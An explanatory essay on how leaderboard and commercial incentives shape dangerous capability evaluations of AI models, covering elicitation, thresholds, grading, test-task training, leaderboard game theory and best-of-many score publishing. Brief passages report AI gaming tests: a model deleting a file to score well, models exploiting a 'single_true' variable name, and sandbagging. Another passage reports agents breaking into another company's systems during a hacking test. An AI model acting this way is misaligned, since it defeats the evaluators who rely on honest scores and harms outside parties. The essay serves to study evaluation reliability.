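# How benchmark incentives shape the design of evaluations for dangerous AI capabilities

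## What dangerous capability evaluations are and how they are built

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping an amateur grow a pathogen or breaking into a power company's network without human guidance. AI developers run these tests on their own models, usually before release. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also run them, as do outside organisations such as SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk. The results influence what safeguards a model gets, who may use it, and sometimes whether the developer releases it.

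Dangerous capability evaluations take most of their methods from ordinary AI testing, which mainly compares models with each other. A high score on an ordinary test can bring a company customers and a researcher a publication. Danger tests offer fewer such rewards, and they can cost a company money if the results warrant restrictions. These incentives can influence many steps in building a danger test, most of which are not visible in the final score.

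### Basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. GSM8K, for example, is a set of grade-school math word problems, and a model earns a point when its answer exactly matches the stored one. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K to distinguish the phenomenon a benchmark is meant to measure (multi-step mathematical reasoning), the task (answering word problems) and the metric (exact match). A leaderboard publicly ranks models by benchmark score or by user votes.

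An evaluation is the whole process of measuring a model, from the tasks, tools and test conditions to the grading and reporting. The same benchmark can give different results under different conditions. In October 2026 OpenAI lowered GPT-6 Astra's published biology score from 61.6% to 59.2% because the original run had allowed web search and the runs for the models listed beside it had not, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026).

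Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, extra computation or further training. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, at first exploited 5% of a common type of memory bug. When another team gave the same model better software, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

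Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it claims to measure. AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators, uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's AIME score is weak evidence of how well it handles large numbers. *Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the articles introducing them offered any evidence of construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses two checks from psychology. The first is that scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together, and the second is that they should track scores on tests of other abilities less closely. A virology test whose scores followed general reasoning scores would do badly on the second check.

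A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or government has said that stronger safeguards are needed. OpenAI's policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, has thresholds named High and Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) explains that in biology, a model is High if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. It is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or could complete the full engineering cycle without human intervention.

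An evaluation can rule a dangerous capability in, by showing that a model has it, or rule it out, by showing that the model lacks it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the model found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack on the official release, while human experts supervised but gave no ideas. That attack rules the capability in, but ruling it out would have required grounds for believing that no realistic amount of prompting, tooling or training could have produced one.

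### Ranking models and detecting a threshold

A danger test is used to determine whether a model's true ability at some task has reached the level at which it becomes dangerous. The result doesn't depend on how other models perform, unlike a leaderboard ranking, which compares models' abilities with each other.

A danger test therefore needs questions that a model slightly below τ usually gets wrong and a model slightly above τ usually gets right. How hard these questions should be depends on what an attacker needs, and does not change when models improve. Rankings are different because a question that every leading model answers correctly, or that none does, is useless for ranking them, so the makers of rankings keep adjusting the difficulty to match the best models.

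One of OpenAI's hacking tests reflects both kinds of reasoning. It consists of 63 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 97.06% in August 2026. The test is therefore saturated, meaning that the best models score too near the ceiling for a leaderboard to tell them apart. It could still be used to determine whether the model was above the High threshold. But OpenAI had picked the puzzles partly because an earlier model rarely solved them. That method suits a test meant to rank models, but the tasks an earlier model failed are not necessarily the ones that stop a criminal.

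Comparisons with other models can also make a danger result sound milder than it is. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) says that an open model performed at or below the level of other open models on two tests about viruses and pathogens, but roughly on par with human experts. The first comparison helps readers judge whether the release adds to what attackers can already download, but they need the second to judge whether open models have become dangerous. Product launches focus on the gap between models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, for example, advertises a 5.5-point lead over a rival on a test of professional work. On a danger test, a gap of that size would matter only if the danger threshold fell between the two scores.

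Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that once people have a reason to push a number in some direction, it stops being a good guide to what it was meant to measure.

### Building a danger test

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) advises builders to start with the decision the test will inform, then use it to work out who might do harm and how, which missing skill holds them back, and how much of that skill would be too much for a model to have. OpenAI's biology tests for GPT-5.6 roughly follow this approach, and the company has published enough about them to show the choices it made.

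A threat model describes who might cause harm and by what means. OpenAI's threat model for its High threshold is a novice who wants to create a known severe biological threat. There is little evidence to support such descriptions, because successful biological attacks are very rare and, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the barriers to them are hard to identify. Money and recognition can influence an evaluation even at this stage, because a risk with an established community of experts and funders is easier to turn into a threat model than one without, regardless of which is more dangerous.

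Evaluation designers next identify the bottleneck, the skill whose absence stops most would-be attackers. OpenAI hypothesizes that novices lack practical laboratory skill, above all the tacit knowledge gained at the bench and the ability to work out why an experiment failed. It built TroubleshootingBench to test this. Scientists with PhDs wrote out procedures they had used themselves, changing several steps in any that came from a publication. They then introduced realistic mistakes, such as poor mixing technique, and described the failed result. The model must identify what went wrong. The benchmark has 156 questions, three for each of 52 procedures.

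These are written questions about laboratory work, with no hands-on component. An uplift study, an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without AI help, would match the threat model more closely, but it takes far more time and money. Written questions can be rerun on every new model at little expense, and adapting an existing test costs even less than writing a new one. OpenAI did this for another of its four High-level tests, which turns 108 multiple-choice questions by the research organisation FutureHouse into open questions. Such reuse is widespread. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of benchmarks took all their material from readily available datasets and another 27.0% took some of it from them, while fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

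A raw score on TroubleshootingBench is hard to interpret without knowing how people perform. OpenAI had 12 independent experts with PhDs answer the questions and used the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%, as its baseline. With 12 people, that figure is close to the third-best score, so recruiting one or two different experts could have changed it. The choice of people also depends on budget. In a discussion under the post *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), the maker of BioLP-bench, a similar benchmark, said he could afford only graduate students, while a comparable test had used PhD-level scientists. A weaker group of humans makes the same model look more dangerous. OpenAI's baseline also doesn't fully match its threat model. If a model beats the experts, that suggests a novice could get expert advice from it, but the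 test doesn't show whether the novice could carry out that advice.

The testers then have to get the model to perform as well as it can. OpenAI ran its tests at the highest reasoning effort and tried various prompts and supporting software. One passage in its report describes maximum effort as a way to get an upper bound on capability, while a later passage correctly calls the results a lower bound. More thorough testing takes more computing time and staff time, and a company racing a competitor to release has little of either to spare. Testers also need a standard for judging whether they have tried hard enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults one company for listing its elicitation methods without arguing that they match what real attackers would try.

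The grading method often decides the result of an evaluation. On OpenAI's virology test, a model gets credit only if it selects every true statement in a list and no false one. All-or-nothing scoring suits a threat model in which the AI acts alone, but it can mislead when the fear is that AI will help a person. Gekker and colleagues point out that a system that gets 90% of a procedure right and fails at the last step scores zero, although a human might supply that step. They also describe a debugging test that compared a system's output with the contents of a file. The system deleted the file, returned nothing and scored almost perfectly. Expert graders would catch more of these problems and give partial credit, but they are expensive. Exact matching, which a computer can do for free, appears in 81.3% of the benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*.

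OpenAI uses the experts' 36.4% as the threshold on TroubleshootingBench, but calls such thresholds "indicative". Scores near the threshold are uncertain. If a model's true success rate were exactly 36.4% and the 156 questions were independent, the standard error of its score would be √(0.364 × 0.636 / 156), about 3.9 percentage points. The 95% margin would be roughly 7.5 points either way, and probably more, since each procedure supplies three related questions. A model that scored 40% could therefore have a true success rate above or below the threshold. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used any uncertainty estimate or statistical test when comparing results.

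For some abilities, no human score is available, and the threshold comes from opinion. OpenAI set the thresholds for two newer tests of virus-related prediction after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it notes that setting them is difficult. Gekker and colleagues want everyone to agree on the threshold at the design stage, so that nobody argues about it once the score is known. This is sound advice because the organisation setting the threshold is often the one that wants to release the model. Companies do revise their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated ones for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

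The last step turns several scores into one decision. GPT-5.6 Sol was above the threshold on three of the four High-level tests, and on the fourth, adapted from FutureHouse, it scored 44.14% against a threshold of 54%. OpenAI treated the model as High. For Critical, it used a majority rule over three tests. After the model scored below the threshold on two, OpenAI skipped the third because it could no longer change the outcome. This saved money, but a company that chose to treat any single score above a threshold as sufficient would have had to run the third test.

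### What a failed test and a passed test show

Confusingly, a model passes a dangerous capability evaluation by succeeding at the dangerous task. Failing means only that the model did not succeed under the conditions the testers tried. It may lack the ability, or it may have had poor tools, misread the question, declined to answer or underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

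OpenAI's protein-binding test, one of its Critical-level tests until September 2026, shows how hard a failure can be to interpret. The model saw five candidate proteins without knowing that exactly one of them binds to the target. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%, while GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model, scored 0.0%. Picking one candidate at random would be right a fifth of the time, which suggests that the zero had more to do with how the model understood the task than with what it knew about proteins. OpenAI retired the test after noticing a different flaw that could raise scores. Some intermediate versions of the model had worked out the answer format from a variable name containing "single_true".

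Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has gone far enough. This objection is hard to answer for a system that might act on its own and use abilities that no tester found. They see more value in evaluations for human misuse, where testers only have to be better than attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities. Testers can also have advantages that attackers lack, such as access to versions of the model without safety training. If the model still fails to show a dangerous ability, that is decent evidence against a risk from amateurs, but much weaker evidence about a state with its own specialists or anyone who has stolen the model.

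A pass is firmer evidence than a failure, but it establishes only that the model succeeded at the task. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), proposes that a skill becomes a dangerous capability when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. Its biological examples show how much success at a task can differ from dangerous capability. In one study, people without expertise who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Yet a laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect of AI on completing a sequence of physical steps. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is limited evidence about those of late 2026. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026),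 OpenAI's newest model scored about 61% on a virology test on which the expert baseline is 21.6%, but the score does not show how much a novice could do with such answers.

Cybersecurity evaluations are closer to the harm they test for, because breaking into a realistic computer system is close to being the harm itself. Even so, a pass shows only the minimum a model can do. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model broke into the AI Security Institute's simulated company network in all 12 attempts, and that the institute believes the model's real abilities go further.

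Companies often have to decide how to treat a model without knowing whether it has a dangerous capability. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the model as High capability as a precaution.

### Capability and propensity

Capability is what a model can do, while propensity is what it tends to do, such as whether it refuses a request for help with a weapon. Many tests called safety benchmarks measure propensity. BioTIER, for example, records which of 542 biology prompts, ranging from harmless to catastrophic, a model refuses. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) notes that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days.

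SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows that a model's refusal rate can change a lot while its capability score barely changes. With OpenAI's external filters off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests in a test about evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Virology scores, which exclude refused questions, stayed between about 59% and 62% across four versions with different safeguards.

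A model's propensity to refuse can also affect its capability score. GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model that OpenAI offers only to approved organisations, has the same weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) as GPT-6 Astra, but refuses less often. On a test of biological risk knowledge, Infobae reports, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and scored 78.3%, while GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% and scored 63.3%. Both scores were below the 80% threshold. OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, so that refusals aren't mistaken for a lack of knowledge, and this put GPT-Rosalind-6 at 85.0%. With this adjustment, the model exceeded the threshold on three of four tests, apparently one more than it would have otherwise.

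A developer can therefore improve its score on a refusal benchmark by training a model to decline more often, without reducing the underlying ability. Anyone who steals the weights or gets around the refusals can still use that ability.

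## How competition on leaderboards distorts scores

Capability scores can also change when the underlying ability barely does. A high leaderboard rank brings a developer users and attention, but some ways of getting one leave the model little better at anything else. A developer can prepare a model for the kind of question on the test, or enter many versions and publish only the best result, often without breaking any rule. Most of the evidence on this comes from ordinary benchmarks.

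### Training on the test task

Machine learning researchers agree that a model should not see the test questions during training. They are less sure about training on the test task, which means preparing a model for the kind of task a benchmark uses. For example, a developer might add question-and-answer exercises to the training text, or try several mixtures of text and keep the one that gives the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), who coined the term in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which helped the runners who did it and which the organisers never banned.

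Developers can match pretraining data to benchmarks quite precisely. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, trains a small classifier to recognise the top 10%, and keeps only the best-matching tenth of the text.

To check for leaked questions, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for copied passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Such a check can catch a reused or reworded question, but a thousand new exercises in the same format could pass. Developers who know the format can write such exercises even if the test questions are kept secret or drawn at random.

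To measure the effect, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took 56 base models, which have had only the first, general stage of training. They compared models from before and after November 2023, around the time developers' reports began to mention such practices. For the same amount of computing power, the newer models scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K. They then trained every model on the same task-relevant data, about 100,000 examples for MMLU and 600,000 for GSM8K. The gap on each test fell to half a point, which was not statistically significant.

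The newer models had become better at multiple-choice questions, so MMLU partly measures skill at its own format. The evidence comes from two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, which usually don't show the model a list of options. Instead, the scoring software checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no advantage on these tests in their usual form, but when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Memorising leaked answers can't easily explain a lead that appears only when the format changes.

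All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the gap may be larger or smaller today. But developers still have the same reasons to prepare for a test.

### The leaderboard game

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, treat a leaderboard as a game between developers. Each model has a true ability θ, which the developers know and the leaderboard's designer does not. Each developer chooses an effort e to spend on training for this particular benchmark, and the model gets a score v(θ, e), which rises with ability and does not fall with effort. The developer's utility is the reward for the model's rank minus the cost of the effort:

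U = R(rank) − c(e)

The theoretical model is based on the assumptions that effort has diminishing returns, that its cost rises at least in proportion to the amount, and that catching up with a stronger AI model is never easier for a weaker one at higher scores than at lower ones.

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own choice. The paper's abstract reports that current benchmarks create games with no such equilibrium, so some developer always has a reason to change what it is doing.

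Suppose developer A's model would score 71 with no special preparation and developer B's would score 70. First place is worth 10, second place is worth nothing, each extra point costs 1, and ties go to A. B can take the lead by buying two points, which raises its score to 72. A then buys one point, which ties the scores and puts A back in first place. They keep adding one point each in turn until B has bought 9 points and A has bought 8, with both models at 79 and A ahead. B would now have to spend 10 in total to win a prize of 10, so it gives up and spends nothing. A can then beat B's 70 without any extra points, so it stops spending too. Now B can again take first place for 2, and the cycle restarts.

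Real developers can't get back money they have already spent on training. Cutting back is best understood as spending less on the next model.

Chen and colleagues prove that if the game does have an equilibrium in which each developer picks one definite level of effort, nobody spends anything on the benchmark and the models rank by true ability. This equilibrium exists only if overtaking is never worth the cost. For every place r from second downwards, the condition is

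c(e_r) ≥ R(r−1) − R(r)

where e_r is the effort that the model in place r needs to pass the model just above it. If the condition fails for a single pair of neighbours, there is no such equilibrium. In the example, B can overtake for 2 and gain 10, so the condition fails. It would hold if first place were worth only 2 more than second, or if A led by nine points.

Whether the claim holds for current benchmarks therefore depends on how close the models' scores are and how much more a higher place is worth. Chen and colleagues don't measure those rewards on any real leaderboard, but they give reasons to expect distortion where scores are close, which happens on saturated tests and also on very hard new tests where every model does badly. The incentive to distort scores is stronger when rewards go only to the winner and weaker when they decline gently from one place to the next.

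The proof also covers only pure strategies, in which each developer settles on one level of effort. The abstract of the conference version of *Leaderboard Incentives* leaves out this limit too. Developers who don't know their rivals' budgets may behave more as if everyone were choosing at random, and the example does have an equilibrium in which both developers choose at random, if they can buy fractions of a point. Each spends nothing one time in ten. The rest of the time, A spends between 0 and 9 and B spends between 1 and 10, with every amount in the range equally likely. Within those ranges, each extra point raises a developer's chance of winning by a tenth, which is worth exactly the 1 that it costs, so neither can gain by changing its plan.

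On average, A then spends 4.05 and B spends 4.95, together using up nine-tenths of the prize. B comes first 49.5% of the time, even though its model is worse. So when random choices are allowed, competition can settle into a pattern in which the order is close to a coin toss. Chen and colleagues conclude instead that the main danger is endless competition, and that a leaderboard that settles will settle in the right order.

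### Tune-before-test

Chen and colleagues study a remedy called tune-before-test, or train-before-test. The evaluator trains every submitted model on the same task data and only then runs the benchmark. If the evaluator supplies training Δ and the developer contributes effort e, the score becomes v(θ, Δ + e). Because returns diminish, a developer's extra effort now raises the score less. In the example, suppose the evaluator's training leaves A's lead at one point but raises the effort needed for each further point from 1 to 6. B would then need effort of 12 for a gain worth 10, so it makes no extra effort, and A has no need to respond.

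The evaluator needs only the smallest Δ at which no developer can profit from overtaking the one ranked just above it, so it doesn't have to train the models until they stop improving.

In a case study, Chen and colleagues used five models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, and treated size as a stand-in for ability. They trained each model on Winogrande, a benchmark that tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, for up to 3,000 steps of eight examples each, and fitted a curve to its scores. If the evaluator did no training, a developer could have changed the ranking with 18 extra steps. If every model first received 500 steps, the 7-billion-parameter model would have needed 5,890 more to match the largest one. If every model first received 3,000 steps, any change in the ranking would have required at least 384,668 more.

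The figure of 384,668 steps comes from extending the fitted curves to about 128 times the range of the data, so it is better read as a very large number than as a precise estimate. Each model was also at least twice the size of the next one down, while rivals at the top of a real leaderboard may be almost equal and could overtake each other with less extra training. On HellaSwag, the smaller models couldn't catch the larger ones through extra training at all, so there was no competition for shared training to reduce. The case study does support the direction of the effect, because overtaking became much harder after a modest amount of shared training.

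Experiments with more models suggest that shared training also makes different benchmarks rank models more similarly. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The average τ between benchmarks rose from 0.52 before the training to 0.76 after it. Leaving ties aside, two benchmarks on average put about 76% of model pairs in the same order before the training and 88% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

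The choice of benchmarks probably helped a little. The researchers excluded six on which the training gave odd results, for instance by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. They also used no model above 14 billion parameters, and most of the tests were multiple choice.

Tests can also agree with each other without measuring the right thing. After the shared training, a single factor explained 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and it correlated with the computing power used for each model. The training may have exposed a general ability by removing incidental differences in how the models were prepared, but it may also have removed real differences that users would care about. Zhang (2026) explains in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* that direct testing shows which model works best immediately, while testing after shared training shows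 which one adapts best.

Someone also has to choose the training data, and the choice affects the score. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one model on 1,000 examples from each of several sources, and its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by over 16% depending on the source. They propose a method that needs no training set. The model first learns the format from one question with a known answer. It then practises on the test questions without their answers, and is rewarded for giving the answer that most of its attempts agree on. This method almost eliminated the average lead of 27 points that specially trained mathematics models had held over their base model. Models that had learned from a stronger model's answers kept some of their lead.

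### Closed models and dangerous tasks

To use tune-before-test, the evaluator must be able to train the model. This is easy with open-weight models, which anyone can download, but many of the strongest models are closed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some companies do not easily allow others to fine-tune their models. They blame those companies, and think that leaderboards using the method would give them a reason to allow it. A company could also train the model itself on data from the evaluator, but the evaluator would have to trust that the company had added nothing else. The method also needs training data, which many benchmarks no longer include, and training every model for every test takes more compute than just running the test.

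Equal preparation makes a ranking fair, but it matters little when testing for dangerous capabilities. A capability threshold concerns what one model could do after as much preparation as an attacker could give it, so training a model before the test is a useful way to elicit its abilities. Wang and Heckel found that base models scored low on a test of clinical diagnosis without preparation, but reached accuracy comparable to doctors' after learning the task. An evaluator who tested them only without preparation would have badly underestimated them. If models respond similarly to tests about pathogens, a low score could reflect an unfamiliar format.

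How much this matters depends on who can train the model. Anyone can train an open-weight model, so its score after training is a good guide to what attackers could get from it. Most attackers can't train a closed model that has no training service, so its score before training is a better guide, unless someone steals the weights.

Special training for a test makes leaderboard comparisons unfair, but it is less of a problem when the test measures dangerous capabilities. If the training has made a model better at fixing failed virology experiments, its higher score reflects a real ability, and it doesn't matter for safety that rival models had less practice. The score misleads only if the model has learned the test's format without the skill.

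This is difficult in practice because the training data would teach the dangerous task, and the evaluator would have to secure both the data and the more dangerous model that resulted. Wang and Heckel's method needs no dataset but still produces such a model. Training on harmless data might be a partial substitute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that a general set of multiple-choice questions removed the newer models' advantage on the rewritten ARC and HellaSwag, although the set did not closely resemble either test. An evaluator could use questions about ordinary laboratory mistakes to accustom a model to the format of a test like TroubleshootingBench, without teaching it anything about pathogens. None of these studies tried this on a danger test, and it would correct only for unfamiliarity with the format.

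### Publishing the best of many entries

Tune-before-test doesn't stop developers from entering many versions of a model and publishing only one score. The best-documented case is on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The site converts these votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a strength π_i and sets the chance that i beats j at π_i / (π_i + π_j).

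Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined several sources of data on about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find models that companies were testing in private, they scraped about 5,800 battles from the site and collected the models' answers about their identity. They found 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, 10 from Google between January and March 2025, and none from academic laboratories. Companies did not have to publish the scores of variants they chose not to release. According to the conference version of the paper, the provider with 27 variants made one model public, which ranked second.

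Publishing only the best of many scores inflates the result even when the variants are equally good. Suppose 27 variants have the same true rating, and each measured rating includes random error with standard deviation σ. Any one variant has a 2.3% chance of scoring more than 2σ above its true rating, but the chance that at least one of the 27 does so is 1 − 0.977^27, or about 46%. A company that publishes only the highest score therefore overstates the true rating by about 2.0σ on average.

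Singh and colleagues tried a small version of this on the real site. They entered two identical copies of a model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, replied that the identical copies' ratings had overlapping confidence intervals and that the difference was statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can keep the higher score and discard the lower one is exploiting noise. Those ratings had margins of about 20 points either way. If these are the usual 95% margins, σ is about 10 points, and the best of 27 equal variants would gain about 20 points.

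Arena makes a stronger point about the size and duration of the effect. Singh and colleagues estimated the gain with a simulation, and Arena objects that they arbitrarily chose the spread of the ratings, which determines the result. The paper's descriptions of the simulation are also hard to reconcile, since one passage gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants and another gives about 50 points from 20. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to shrink towards zero as new votes come in.

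New votes gradually dilute the surplus in a model's score. If a model collected 2,000 votes before release and 2,000 after, about half of the original surplus would remain. The surplus is largest at launch, when a high rank probably brings the most publicity. For companies that had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, Arena promised to label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

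Arena also argues that private testing helps companies find their best model, which benefits everyone. This is true when the variants really differ, but the winner is the one Arena's voters prefer. Willison, who blogs about language models, notes that voters tend to prefer bulleted lists and answers of a certain length.

The two sides also disagree about access. Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an undisclosed privilege of a few companies. Arena responds that it published its policy in March 2024, that any provider may test as many variants as capacity allows, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they say their experience of entering models led to the study. Their interest in the result is a reason to check their claims, but Arena has an interest too. In its reply, Arena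 does not dispute the count of 27 and confirms that it publishes results only for publicly available models.

Private variants also bring in data, because each battle sends a user's prompt to the company whose model is answering. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and put open models at 40.9%. Most of that dispute is about definitions, since the paper counts models with fully open code and data separately, at 8.9%. Adding them to the open-weight models gives 38.6%.

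The prompts are useful because users repeat some of them. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word the following month. To see what a company could gain, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of one model with different shares of Arena data and compared them with a Llama model on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from the site. The share of comparisons their model won rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70% Arena data. The gain did not carry over to general knowledge, since the model's MMLU score fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena points out that an AI judge decided these comparisons, not human voters. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can train for this kind of prompt, but not how far that would raise a model on the real leaderboard.

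### Effects on test design

Leaderboards rank models by a single score, and the way a designer calculates that score affects how easily a developer can rig the ranking. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) treat each task in a benchmark as a voter, and training on that task's data as a bribe that makes the voter rank one model first. They then count how many tasks a developer must train on to top the leaderboard. On a benchmark of 24 reasoning tasks, the median model needed training on 13 tasks if the leaderboard averaged the scores, and on 22 if it used the mean win rate, which is the share of rivals a model beats, averaged over the tasks.

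This makes cheating more expensive without changing a question, but a win rate can't show whether a model has reached a capability threshold.

Scores also depend on the mix of questions. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes 100 simulations that built tests of 1,000 questions using four sampling methods. Changing the mix changed scores and reversed some comparisons between models. A designer who combines virology, chemistry and laboratory planning into one "biology score" is also choosing a mix, and a model that is dangerous in only one of these areas could get an unremarkable average.

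Competition also favours tests that a computer can grade. A developer that chooses its training data by benchmark results has to run the benchmark repeatedly and can't wait for experts to read the answers. ArenaHard replaced human voters with an AI judge, and developers use it widely to predict how a model will do on the live site. Computing demands also influence research on better leaderboards. Zhang and colleagues started with nine benchmarks on which models write out their answers and kept only two, partly because the others took too much computing. Exact matching, which Bean and colleagues found in most benchmarks, suits repeated automatic grading very well.

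None of these studies asked the designers of tests for dangerous capabilities about their choices, so the effect of leaderboard competition on those tests is an inference, but the incentive is fairly clear. A designer who wants every company to run a test on every new model can persuade them more easily if the test has a few hundred written questions, an automatic grader and a percentage score that can be listed beside last year's. An uplift study usually has a wide margin of error, and repeating it for the next model means recruiting new participants. If they are more skilled than the last group, the two results are hard to compare.

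## Why developers may want low or alarming results on danger tests

A company that wants high leaderboard scores may prefer a low score on a danger test, because a high one can bring delays, expensive safeguards and attention from regulators. But it may also welcome an alarming result, since customers will often pay for the same ability that makes a model dangerous.

### How a low score can pay

Suppose a model's true ability is 75 on some scale and the capability threshold is 70. Testers who give the model simple tools and one attempt at each task measure 65, and the developer reports that the model is below the threshold. The developer can reach this wrong conclusion without falsifying any numbers if it stops looking for better results too soon.

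On a leaderboard, a developer would work hard to find the missing 10 points. On a danger test it would pay for them twice, once for the extra testing and again for whatever the threshold requires. Let c be the cost of thorough elicitation and D the cost of delay and safeguards. Let q be the developer's own estimate of the chance that the model is really above the threshold, p the chance that releasing such a model without safeguards leads to a disaster, and L the part of the loss that would fall on the company. Assume that weak testing always gives a score below the threshold and that the safeguards work. A company that considers only its own costs then gains from thorough elicitation when

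q(pL − D) > c

If c is 3, D is 20, L is 1,000 and the developer thinks the odds are even, p has to be above 2.6%. The calculation includes harm to everyone else only if courts, governments or the company's own principles require it.

A fixed safety margin could compensate for weak elicitation, but it would penalise careful testers. If weak elicitation can hide up to 10 points, a regulator could lower a threshold of 70 to 60, which would catch a model that scored 65. But a model with a true ability of 62 would then trigger the safeguards after thorough testing and escape them, with a score of 52, after poor testing. The margin would have to be smaller for developers that could show they had tested thoroughly.

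### What a high score costs

OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra gives some idea of the size of D. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It paused internal work with the model wherever that work did not meet stricter security rules. By 1 September it had decided that the model was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes several weeks of delays to parts of development and release, and a plan to let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced security work at first. OpenAI also warned customers that its new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks. The danger finding does not account for all the disruption, because OpenAI had also paused some large training runs after an incident in which AI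 agents taking a hacking test broke into another company's systems.

OpenAI still released the model, though the finding delayed it by some weeks and made it less convenient for customers. Even a few weeks' delay can be expensive. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report that Anthropic told investors that new models drive its revenue and that staying at the frontier inherently involves a continuous series of overlapping releases. The company released a new version of its Opus model 10 days after its chief executive published an essay calling for slower progress.

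Legal penalties are small by comparison. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published safety framework. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*, or about $1 million every 16 minutes. The fine is a weak deterrent, but it gives companies a reason to make vague promises in their frameworks.

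D also depends on which safeguards a company already has. Anthropic treats its recent models as able to help people with basic technical training make known biological weapons, and has put the matching safeguards in place. Another high score in that area therefore changes little for the company. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) reports 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, both above the 0.80 mark for notable ability. The incentive to find a low result should be strongest just below the next threshold, where a high score would require new safeguards.

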